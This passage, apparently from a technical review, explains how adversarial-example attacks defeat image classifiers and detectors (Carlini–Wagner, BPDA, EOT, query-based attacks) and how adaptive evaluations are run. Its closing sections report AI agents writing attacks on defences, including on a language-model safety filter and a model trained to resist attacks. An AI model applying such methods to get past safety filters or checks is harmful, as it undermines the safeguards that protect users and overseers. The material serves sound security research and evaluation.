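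This is logically correct, because the extra class is predicted exactly when U exceeds τ, but the attack rarely found an example that worked. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of the new term. The detector computes U from softmax probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of *c* works throughout the search. Several of the candidate losses had failed for the same reason in 2016.

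Suppose half of the random runs choose the target and half choose the original class, each by a lead of 20 logits. U is then 0.5, far above the threshold. The attacker needs to switch the second half to the target, but a small change to the image moves their probabilities by only about a billionth for each logit it shifts, so the attacker can't tell from U which way to change the image. The threshold is also a problem, because with a top logit of 10, the target can never lead the extra class by more than 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 logits, even when all the runs agree.

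Carlini and Wagner then gave up on putting U into the objective and went after its cause. U is small when all the random networks give the same answer. They therefore drew *K* random dropout patterns, fixed them to get *K* ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the margin loss on each:

ℓ′(*x*′) = ℓ_{Z₁}(*x*′) + … + ℓ_{Z_K}(*x*′)

If *K* is large enough and every sampled network chooses the target, new random networks will probably choose it too. The paper calls the formula an average, but it is a sum. The two differ only by a factor of *K*, which the search for *c* compensates for.

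The floor in the margin loss removes any gain from extending a lead the target already has. Suppose the target leads by 10 logits on one network and trails by 2 on another. Without a floor, the losses are −10 and 2, and the optimiser could lower their sum by extending the lead on the first network. With κ = 0, the losses are 0 and 2, so only the second network affects the search.

The new loss succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, at a mean distance of 3.68 compared with 2.05 without the detector. The examples also fooled a model trained on different data 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when Carlini and Wagner let the mean distance grow to 4.23. They presumably transferred well because they already had to work on networks that the attacker had not seen exactly. This approach of optimising an average over random outcomes became a general way to attack randomised defences.

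Carlini and Wagner say that dropout required the largest changes of any detector they tested. But on MNIST, their figure for kernel density estimation, 3.81, is slightly higher than their figure for dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout clearly required the largest changes, since it raised the mean distance by 95% and density estimation did not raise it at all. Even then, the altered photographs often looked the same as the originals.

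### Detectors that needed no new loss

The attack defeated the other five detectors without any change to its loss. Two of them showed that a detector can learn a quirk of the data or of an attack instead of a property of adversarial examples.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns ordered from most to least variation across the training images. They found that adversarial examples relied unusually heavily on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the black border around almost every digit. Because of this border, the last patterns consist largely of border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. Existing attacks happened to brighten some of those pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, valid and adversarial images did not differ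 detectably. Even on MNIST, an attacker who leaves the last patterns unchanged escapes detection.

Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first few patterns and trained a classifier on them. With 25 patterns, their network was almost three times as robust as the same network with all 784, but it was still less robust and less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner found no benefit when they applied the idea to a convolutional network.

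Li and Li's group proposed two methods, one of which blurs each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it. When the attacker didn't know about the blur, it undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, and the attacker needed changes three times as large to succeed. But averaging is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and ran their usual attack. The mean distance between the original and adversarial images did not increase. The group's other method checked the hidden layers for unusual patterns. On MNIST, the full version rejected 92% of valid images and detected only 8% of adversarial ones.

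Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a set of suspect images with a set of valid ones. The test could detect FGSM or the saliency map attack from 50 images. It missed the Carlini–Wagner attack with sets of 100 MNIST images, and even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Recommendations and limits

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it with a strong iterative attack, and never with FGSM or the saliency map attack alone. Evaluators should then attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it, by writing a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector. In their slides for *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected*, they describe this step as computing gradients through the full defence. Finally, evaluators should test whether high-confidence examples transfer.

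They also asked researchers to report a detector's two error rates separately and include the detection rate at 1% false positives, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if all its mistakes are missed attacks, or useless if it rejects many valid images. They asked researchers to give the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of a success rate at one arbitrary distance, and to release their code. Researchers have not always followed this advice. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a detector featured at a leading conference in 2018 and found that its original test set contained only adversarial examples, which made false positives impossible to count.

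Carlini and Wagner also recommended testing on more than MNIST, and this advice applies to their own study, which used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, with images of 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels. They left out ImageNet because undefended ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack. That is a reasonable argument about classifiers, but they did not test whether it also holds for detectors, and Li's group had made its claims on ImageNet. Results can change completely between two datasets, as they did for the density detector. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild Grosse's detector without the original code, but they checked that their version reproduced the published results.

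### When fooling one network alerts the other

The usual way to attack a detector became minimising the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score, where the attacker chooses the weight λ. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identified a common failure of this method, which they call perturbation waste. The attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer, using up its permitted change on a condition it has already met. There may be no single λ that suits both the start and the end of the search, and the same problem arises with *c*.

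The first remedy is to work on one condition at a time. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the image is not yet in the target class, and the detector's gradient if it is. The combined classifier G already works somewhat like this, because the margin loss depends only on the highest-scoring rival class.

Taking turns can fail when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes the last. The second remedy subtracts from one gradient the part that lies along the other. Suppose the classifier's gradient is (2, 1) and the detector's is (−1, 1). A step against the classifier's gradient lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score. The part of (2, 1) that lies along (−1, 1) is (0.5, −0.5), and subtracting it leaves (1.5, 1.5). A small step against (1.5, 1.5) still lowers the classifier's loss and, to a first approximation, leaves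 the detector's score unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They tried both remedies on three of them, but only the subtraction method on the steganalysis detector, which could process just one image per second. The table gives targeted success rates when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of valid images and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01:

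| Detector | Highest rate in the original evaluation | Highest rate from the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (hidden trapdoors) | 2% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% |

Every success rate rose to 100% at the more common limit of 8/255. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the steganalysis detector's original final stage with a small neural network, so that result tests the detector's features more than the exact published system. Against dense layer analysis, alternating between the two objectives succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 37% for removing the conflict between them. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly.

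### Detectors since 2025

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why detection has been no easier than classification. It proves that anyone with a detector robust out to a distance ε could build a classifier similarly robust out to ε/2. Given an image that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class. The search will succeed because the unaltered original is in range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, and the detector rejects misclassified images within that distance, so the returned class is correct. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check published claims. Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any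 that existed.

Recent detectors still perform much worse when the attacker knows about them. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) looks for sudden jumps in how an image's representation changes from one layer to the next. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the attacker unaware of the detector, it scored 99.99 at separating adversarial from valid images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers then added the detector's score to the attack's loss, with three different weights. At a 5% false-positive rate and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack failed on only 21% to 23% of images.

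The orthogonal attack was less effective against this detector, failing on 34% of images, so a weighted sum is sometimes stronger. Yun and colleagues also measured the conflict that Bryniarski's group had described, and found that the gradients for fooling the classifier and for evading the main part of the detector pointed in opposing directions on 99.8% of the images they examined. When they paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, the weighted attack failed on 93% of images. That figure is an upper bound on robustness, and they leave stronger attacks on the detector to future work.

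Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard detectors using the detectors' own scores, at the same limit of 8/255. On three image datasets, 97% to 100% of successful adversarial examples got past them. The paper's own detector is a second network that rejects an image when it gives too little probability to the class the first network chose. After training on examples designed to fool both networks, it let through 51% to 57% of adversarial examples. Without that training, it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10.

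They also ran an L2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, which the second network had not been trained on. About 95% of its examples went undetected on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 38% did on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The size of the permitted change probably explains much of this difference. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so the L2 attack's limit of 3.0 allowed much larger changes than those the detector was trained on. For a 96 × 96 image, the standard size in STL-10, the same calculation gives 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict.

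## Hidden gradients and the practice of adaptive evaluation

By 2018, researchers routinely tested their proposed defences with iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and several new defences appeared to withstand both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine appeared strong because they deprived the attack of a usable gradient.

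### How a defence loses its gradient

In defensive distillation, rounding accidentally hid the gradients. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes this problem unavoidable, and they describe three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process an image repeatedly before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the rounds, so fifty rounds with a slope of 0.5 each shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and fifty rounds with a slope of 2 enlarge it by a factor of about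 10¹⁵.

### A stand-in on the backward pass

A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network to get the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying slopes along the way. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) leaves the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces the component that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation.

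The simplest case is a classifier *f* behind a preprocessor *g* that cleans up the image without changing it much, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The slope of *g* is then roughly 1, and the attacker can use:

∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* = *x̂* ≈ ∇ₓ *f*(*x*) at *x* = *g*(*x̂*)

In other words, the attacker cleans the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the original one.

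Suppose *g* rounds a single pixel to the nearest quarter, and the rival class leads the target by 3 − 5*g*(*x*) logits. The attack brightens the pixel in steps of 0.05:

| Pixel | After rounding | Rival's lead | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | −5 |

With the true gradient, the attack stays at 0.30. With BPDA, it continues through steps that have no visible effect and succeeds at 0.65. An attacker who dropped the rounding from *both* passes would be attacking 3 − 5*x* and would stop just above 0.60. The defence rounds that to 0.50, so the rival would still be ahead. Athalye and colleagues likewise found in practice that replacing the component on both passes did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against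 another.

When the component does not resemble the identity function, the attacker needs a better stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a row of digits, where digit *k* of *l* is 1 if the pixel exceeds *k*/*l*. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1). (They write that rounding this value down gives the true digit, but only rounding it up does.)

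The choice of stand-in can greatly affect how well the attack works. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried three stand-ins against a thermometer-encoded network. The network's robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity function, 8.9% with a single learned linear layer, and 3.7% with a small learned network. For JPEG compression, however, the identity function worked best.

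### Averaging over the defence's randomness

For random defences, Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over the random choices. If the defence applies a transformation *t* drawn from a distribution *T*, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of *n* draws approximates it:

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*t*ᵢ(*x*))

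Suppose brightening a pixel changes the loss by −3, 1, −2 and 0 per unit under four draws. The average is −1, so the attack should brighten the pixel, but an attacker who saw only the second draw would darken it.

Carlini and Wagner had used a similar method against the dropout detector, but they fixed a set of random networks at the start. EOT draws a new set at every step, so the attack is less likely to fit one particular set. One of the nine defences randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border, allowing 12,528 combinations. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten trials.

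Ten draws per step were enough against another of the defences, which switches off neurons at random. More draws can still help the attacker. *SmoothShift* (2026), which proposes a random defence for models that answer questions about images, reports that increasing the number of draws generally lowered accuracy further, though it stayed above that of the undefended model. The robustness of a random defence should therefore be reported with the number of draws used to test it.

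### Results for the nine defences

The table lists the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. The last column gives each defence's accuracy under attack when it is used alone, without adversarial training.

| Defence | What it does | How the attack got through | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixels into rows of digits | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
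| Local intrinsic dimensionality | measures distances to neighbouring images | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes size and position at random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more probable ones | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generated one | BPDA | 55% |

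Athalye and colleagues count the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one. They used projected gradient descent against the defences that claimed L∞ robustness, and the L2 Carlini–Wagner objective against the two that claimed L2 robustness (the input transformations and Defense-GAN).

Defense-GAN relies on a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image of a digit. The defence searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that instead. Its inventors had run the Carlini–Wagner attack through the whole procedure. With no limit on distance, the attack fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took these low rates as a sign of broken gradients and changed the variable of the search:

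minimise ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖₂² + *c*·ℓ(*G*(*z*))

This is the Carlini–Wagner objective with *G* in place of tanh. The attack searches only images that the generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The search always succeeded, at a mean L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 on the undefended network.

The real Defense-GAN survived this attack because its search was imprecise and moved the adversarial images to different ones. These errors gave it some protection, which its inventors had not intended. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with an L2 penalty, which reduced its accuracy to 55% at distances of up to about 4.0.

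The inventors of the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality had also drawn the wrong conclusion from the same objective. They added the detector's score to the Carlini–Wagner loss, as an informed attacker would, and the attack never succeeded. The score depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the image moves, so the gradient pointed towards the wrong neighbours. Athalye and colleagues left the score out of the loss and made high-confidence adversarial examples. The detector accepted 97% of these, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

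Two of the nine defences, both of which used adversarial training, did not hide their gradients. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031 and the other 15% at 0.015, in line with their inventors' claims. Adding a gradient-hiding defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. A thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training had seemed to keep 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. This was well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the network's training had relied on a weaker attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective, but it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

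Later tests with both repairs have confirmed the older results. In *DRIFT* (2025), all four networks tested had 0% accuracy under attack when defended by JPEG compression, and at most about 11% when defended by a series of random transformations. DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative diffusion model, has no result in that comparison because computing the full gradient needed more memory than the researchers' hardware had. The missing result does not show whether DiffPure is robust. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

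### Attacking through queries alone

A black-box attacker has no backward pass to repair. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the structure of the Carlini–Wagner attack but estimates the gradient from the model's answers. Its loss uses class probabilities F, which online services often return, instead of logits:

*f*(*x*′) = max( max{log F_i : *i* ≠ *t*} − log F_t , −κ )

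The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, because the softmax divides each exponentiated logit by the same sum. The attacker can therefore compute the margin loss without seeing the logits, as long as the service returns enough decimal places and no probability rounds to zero.

To estimate the slope for pixel value *i*, ZOO raises it by a tiny amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

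slope ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h*·eᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·eᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here eᵢ is the change that affects only that value. If the loss is 3.98 at a pixel value of 0.51 and 4.02 at 0.49, the estimated slope is −0.04/0.02 = −2.

Estimating each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 536,406 for a 299 × 299 colour image. A white-box attacker gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass. Because 10,000 full steps on the large image would take more than five billion queries, ZOO estimates and updates only a small batch of pixel values at a time. Even so, Carlini and colleagues write in their 2019 guide that it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries.

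ZOO can succeed where a defence breaks the backward pass but leaves the loss itself smooth. It fails where the loss is flat. In the rounding example, a pixel at 0.30 rounds to 0.25 whether the attacker adds or subtracts 0.0001, so the estimated slope is zero. BPDA still works in this case. Randomness also causes problems for ZOO, because dividing by a tiny 2*h* magnifies any noise. With *h* = 0.0001, random errors of up to 0.01 in the loss can shift the estimated slope by up to 100. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common cause of failure in gradient-free attacks at the time.

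Averaging repeated queries reduces random noise but cannot remove an error that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that uses this principle by distorting the returned scores in a consistent direction. The defence withstood averaging and an attack that tries to learn the defence's pattern. According to the paper, this does not prove that the consistent distortion was the reason.

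### Checks that expose a weak evaluation

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues collects checks that help to tell whether an attack failed because the defence is robust or because the attack is broken. Most of them compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other.

| Check | Result to expect | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of iterations | the success rate stays the same | the attack had not finished |
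| Remove the limit on distance | the attack succeeds on every image | the attack is stuck |
| Raise the limit in stages | the success rate rises steadily | the attack is faulty |
| Compare iterative attacks with single-step ones | iterative attacks do better | the steps lead to a dead end |
| Compare white-box attacks with black-box and transfer attacks | white-box attacks do better | the defence hides its gradient |
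| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | they find nothing that the attack missed | the search is poor |
| Fix the defence's random choices | the attack succeeds | the fault lies elsewhere in the attack |
| Remove the defence but keep the other changes to the model | the attack succeeds | those other changes are blocking it |

Some limits on robustness apply to every classifier. An attacker allowed an L∞ distortion of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of another class is less than 9, so a claim of robustness at L2 distances above 9 must be wrong.

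Applying two of the checks to results the inventors already had would have exposed problems with defences from the 2018 group. Examples transferred from another model had lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The Carlini–Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no distance limit, so any success rate below 100% should have raised suspicion.

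For L2 distance, the guide recommends starting with the Carlini–Wagner attack and then adapting it. A minimum-distance attack needs only one run to plot accuracy against the size of the change, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each limit or a search over limits for each image.

White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though attacking one defence took a million. According to the guide, there is little reason to stop early, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The guide also recommends trying about ten random starting points, and running a targeted attack towards each wrong class as well as an untargeted attack.

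Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds on images 1 and 2 out of four and another succeeds only on image 3, the better attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but trying both leaves 25%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list as a pass-or-fail test, because a worthless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences they knew did not satisfy them all. They also discourage researchers from citing the study of ten detectors to justify tests against an oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it, and they regret not having said so.

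### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

The advice had an effect. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all of them. The defences' inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, in which nobody replied.

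The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and most were close to plain gradient descent with a better loss. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how the new defence differed. Some had used a loss whose maximum was not an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Several papers had also combined their defence with adversarial training based on a weak attack, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

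One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to hide its gradient. In each layer, it keeps the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has outputs of 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, with *k* = 2, and the next layer adds the first two, subtracts the third and ignores the fourth. The result is 3.00 + 2.01 = 5.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, that output is kept instead of the second, and the result drops to 3.00 − 2.02 = 0.98. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same change would move the result only from 3.01 to 2.99. The gradient at the original image does not reflect the drop, because the third output is set to zero there and contributes nothing to the gradient.

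Such a jump disrupts a gradient taken at a single point much more than one averaged over many points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used NES (natural evolution strategies), a method designed for black-box attacks, even though they had full access to the model. NES measures the loss at many random points around the image and estimates which direction lowers it on average. It works like EOT, except that the attacker supplies the noise. Against a version of the defence with adversarial training, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

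Another of the thirteen defences, from a paper subtitled *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, detects adversarial examples with two opposing tests. A valid image should keep its class when random noise is added, but a short gradient attack should change that class easily, since ordinary images lie close to a boundary. An adversarial example just past the boundary tends to fail the noise test, and one far past it tends to fail the gradient test. An example at an intermediate distance can pass both, although the tests had looked difficult to satisfy together. Tramèr and colleagues made a strongly misclassified image and searched along the straight line between it and the original for such a point, which reduced robust accuracy to zero.

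In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that evaluations lacking rigour still often hold it back.

### Can a program build the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Yao and colleagues tested something close to this claim a year later. Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, builds attacks from the tools of earlier ones: attack algorithms (including the Carlini–Wagner attack), loss functions, EOT, BPDA with three stand-ins, and the removal of layers. Given a defended model, it first looks for changes that make the model easier to attack, then tries combinations of attack and loss on a small sample of images. It keeps the best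 quarter of these combinations and retests them on larger samples.

They compared it on 24 models with AutoAttack, the fixed suite of four attacks. On ten of the models it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples. On the others it did about as well and was typically twice as fast. The search chose cross-entropy less often than losses that compare the leading classes, as the margin loss does. For three of the defences, hand-made attacks provide a further comparison. The figures are robust accuracy, so lower is better for the attacker:

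| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | **0.16%** |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | **0%** |
| A detector that rejects low-confidence images | 77.64% | **26.87%** | 31.6% |

The search beat the human attack on one defence and did nearly as well on the other two. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues had removed NES, the method that worked best, to see whether the search could find another attack that worked, and it did. Against the second defence, it found a fairly weak attack that got past the detector because its examples did not produce overconfident predictions.

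A failed automated search is as hard to interpret as any other failed attack. At a smaller L∞ limit of 4/255, the search left an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with 63.56% robust accuracy. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit for each attack to 30 seconds per image, at least ten times the usual limit, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. They also acknowledge that the program can only combine the tools it has, and that people would still have to invent new ones.

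Language-model agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, which removes that restriction in principle. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 defence papers whose code the researchers could run, filtered from an initial 612,495 papers. It also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. A defence counts as broken if the agent cuts accuracy to less than half its normal level.

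The agent worked in four stages, and the table shows how many of the 51 implementations it got through with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version of the study:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacked. The rest was obfuscated gradients, the problem that Athalye and colleagues had described. No agent correctly identified a fix for these, although BPDA and EOT had been published seven years earlier. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a made-up gradient that returned the sum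 of the pixels. Giving the model the published attack on a defence did not help much either.

Results improved within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences, up from 21% for the best earlier model. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Models have advanced a long way since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. However, Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings, and a success in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

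The claim from 2020 still holds for a fixed suite of attacks, which can miss most of a defence's weaknesses, as AutoAttack did with the low-confidence detector. It no longer holds in general, because programs now choose losses, replace gradients and tune attacks to a particular defence. On some defences, they do this better than the people who first tried.

The newest evidence comes from language-model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that the best way to attack image defences was usually for a person to write some code and let it run, whereas expert humans were still breaking language-model defences that automated attacks could not. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote the code, repeatedly proposing, programming and testing new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. Against one safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded 80% of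 the time, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a model trained to resist such attacks, the rates were 100% and 82%.

*Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. The results depended heavily on the library of earlier attacks. On one test, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it could build on all of them, but 2.12 when it started from a single one.

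## How the attack compares with current image attacks

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack still does about as well as the best newer attacks on undefended networks for small images when it runs its full search of tens of thousands of steps. The newer attacks need only a few hundred steps, and some do clearly better on networks trained to resist attack. The L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack has fallen much further behind newer attacks than the L2 version.

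### What its successors changed

The original attack spends most of its running time searching for the constant *c*, because each trial value needs a complete descent. Evaluators cannot avoid the search by fixing one value, because the best constant differs between images. On MNIST, Rony found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger constants.

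EAD, the attack by Chen and colleagues that transferred well to distilled networks, keeps this search and changes the distance. It minimises:

*c*·*f*(*x*′) + β‖*x*′ − *x*‖₁ + ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂²

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and penalising it concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The penalty has weight β, and setting β to 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner objective. The tanh change of variables did not work with the L1 penalty. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distance stayed at about 22. They replaced tanh with a shrinkage rule. After each gradient step, a pixel that has moved by β or less from its original value returns to it, and any other pixel moves back by β. With β = 0.05, a pixel that has gone from 0.50 to 0.53 returns to 0.50, while one that has gone from 0.50 to 0.62 moves back to 0.57. Under this rule, the same increase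 in β cut the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6.

EAD reduces the L1 distance but increases the other distances. On ImageNet, the version that picks the result with the lowest L1 distance cut that distance from 232 to 41. It raised the L2 distance from 0.71 to 1.60 and the largest change to a single value from 0.03 to 0.29.

Rony's attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), does away with *c*. The gradient decides only the direction of each step, and a separate rule sets the size of the total change:

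1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a set length and take a step.
2. If the current image is adversarial, reduce the distance ε by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the total change so that its L2 length is exactly ε, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

In the one-dimensional example used earlier, the class boundary lies at a distance of 3. Starting from ε = 1, DDN crosses it after 23 increases, when ε reaches 3.07. Decreases and increases then alternate, and each pair multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the adversarial distances fall slowly towards 3. Because DDN scales the gradient, it still works when the gradient is very small, unless the gradient has rounded to zero.

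DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues extended the idea to L0, L1 and L∞ in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), with an attack called FMN. They argue that rescaling every change to a length of exactly ε stops the attack from exploring, particularly under distances that favour changing few pixels. FMN therefore shortens a change only when its length exceeds ε. It also returns to the difference of logits as its loss.

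FMN needs no starting value for ε because it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the correct class's lead by the slope of that lead. In the one-dimensional example, a lead of 6 logits that falls by 2 per unit gives 6/2 = 3, which is exact because the lead falls linearly. Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it raises and lowers ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage shrinks during the run so that the search converges. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, starts with no limit so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

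Matyasko and Chau's *PDPGD* (2021) keeps the weighted sum of distance and loss but adjusts the weight during a single run. It describes the search as a game between two players, in which one changes the image to lower the weighted sum and the other raises the weight on the loss while the network still classifies the image correctly. In the one-dimensional example, *c* could climb from 1 to 3 during one descent, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search starts a new descent for every value. For L0, L1 and L∞, the attack handles the distance in a separate step, much as EAD does with its shrinkage rule.

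### Strength with the full number of steps

Rony compared untargeted versions of DDN and the original attack on undefended networks, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The full Carlini–Wagner search tried nine constants with up to 10,000 steps each, stopping early when possible. The table gives mean L2 distances, and every attack in it succeeded on at least 99.4% of images.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, full search | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
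|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59 | **1.40** | 1.46 | 1.42 |
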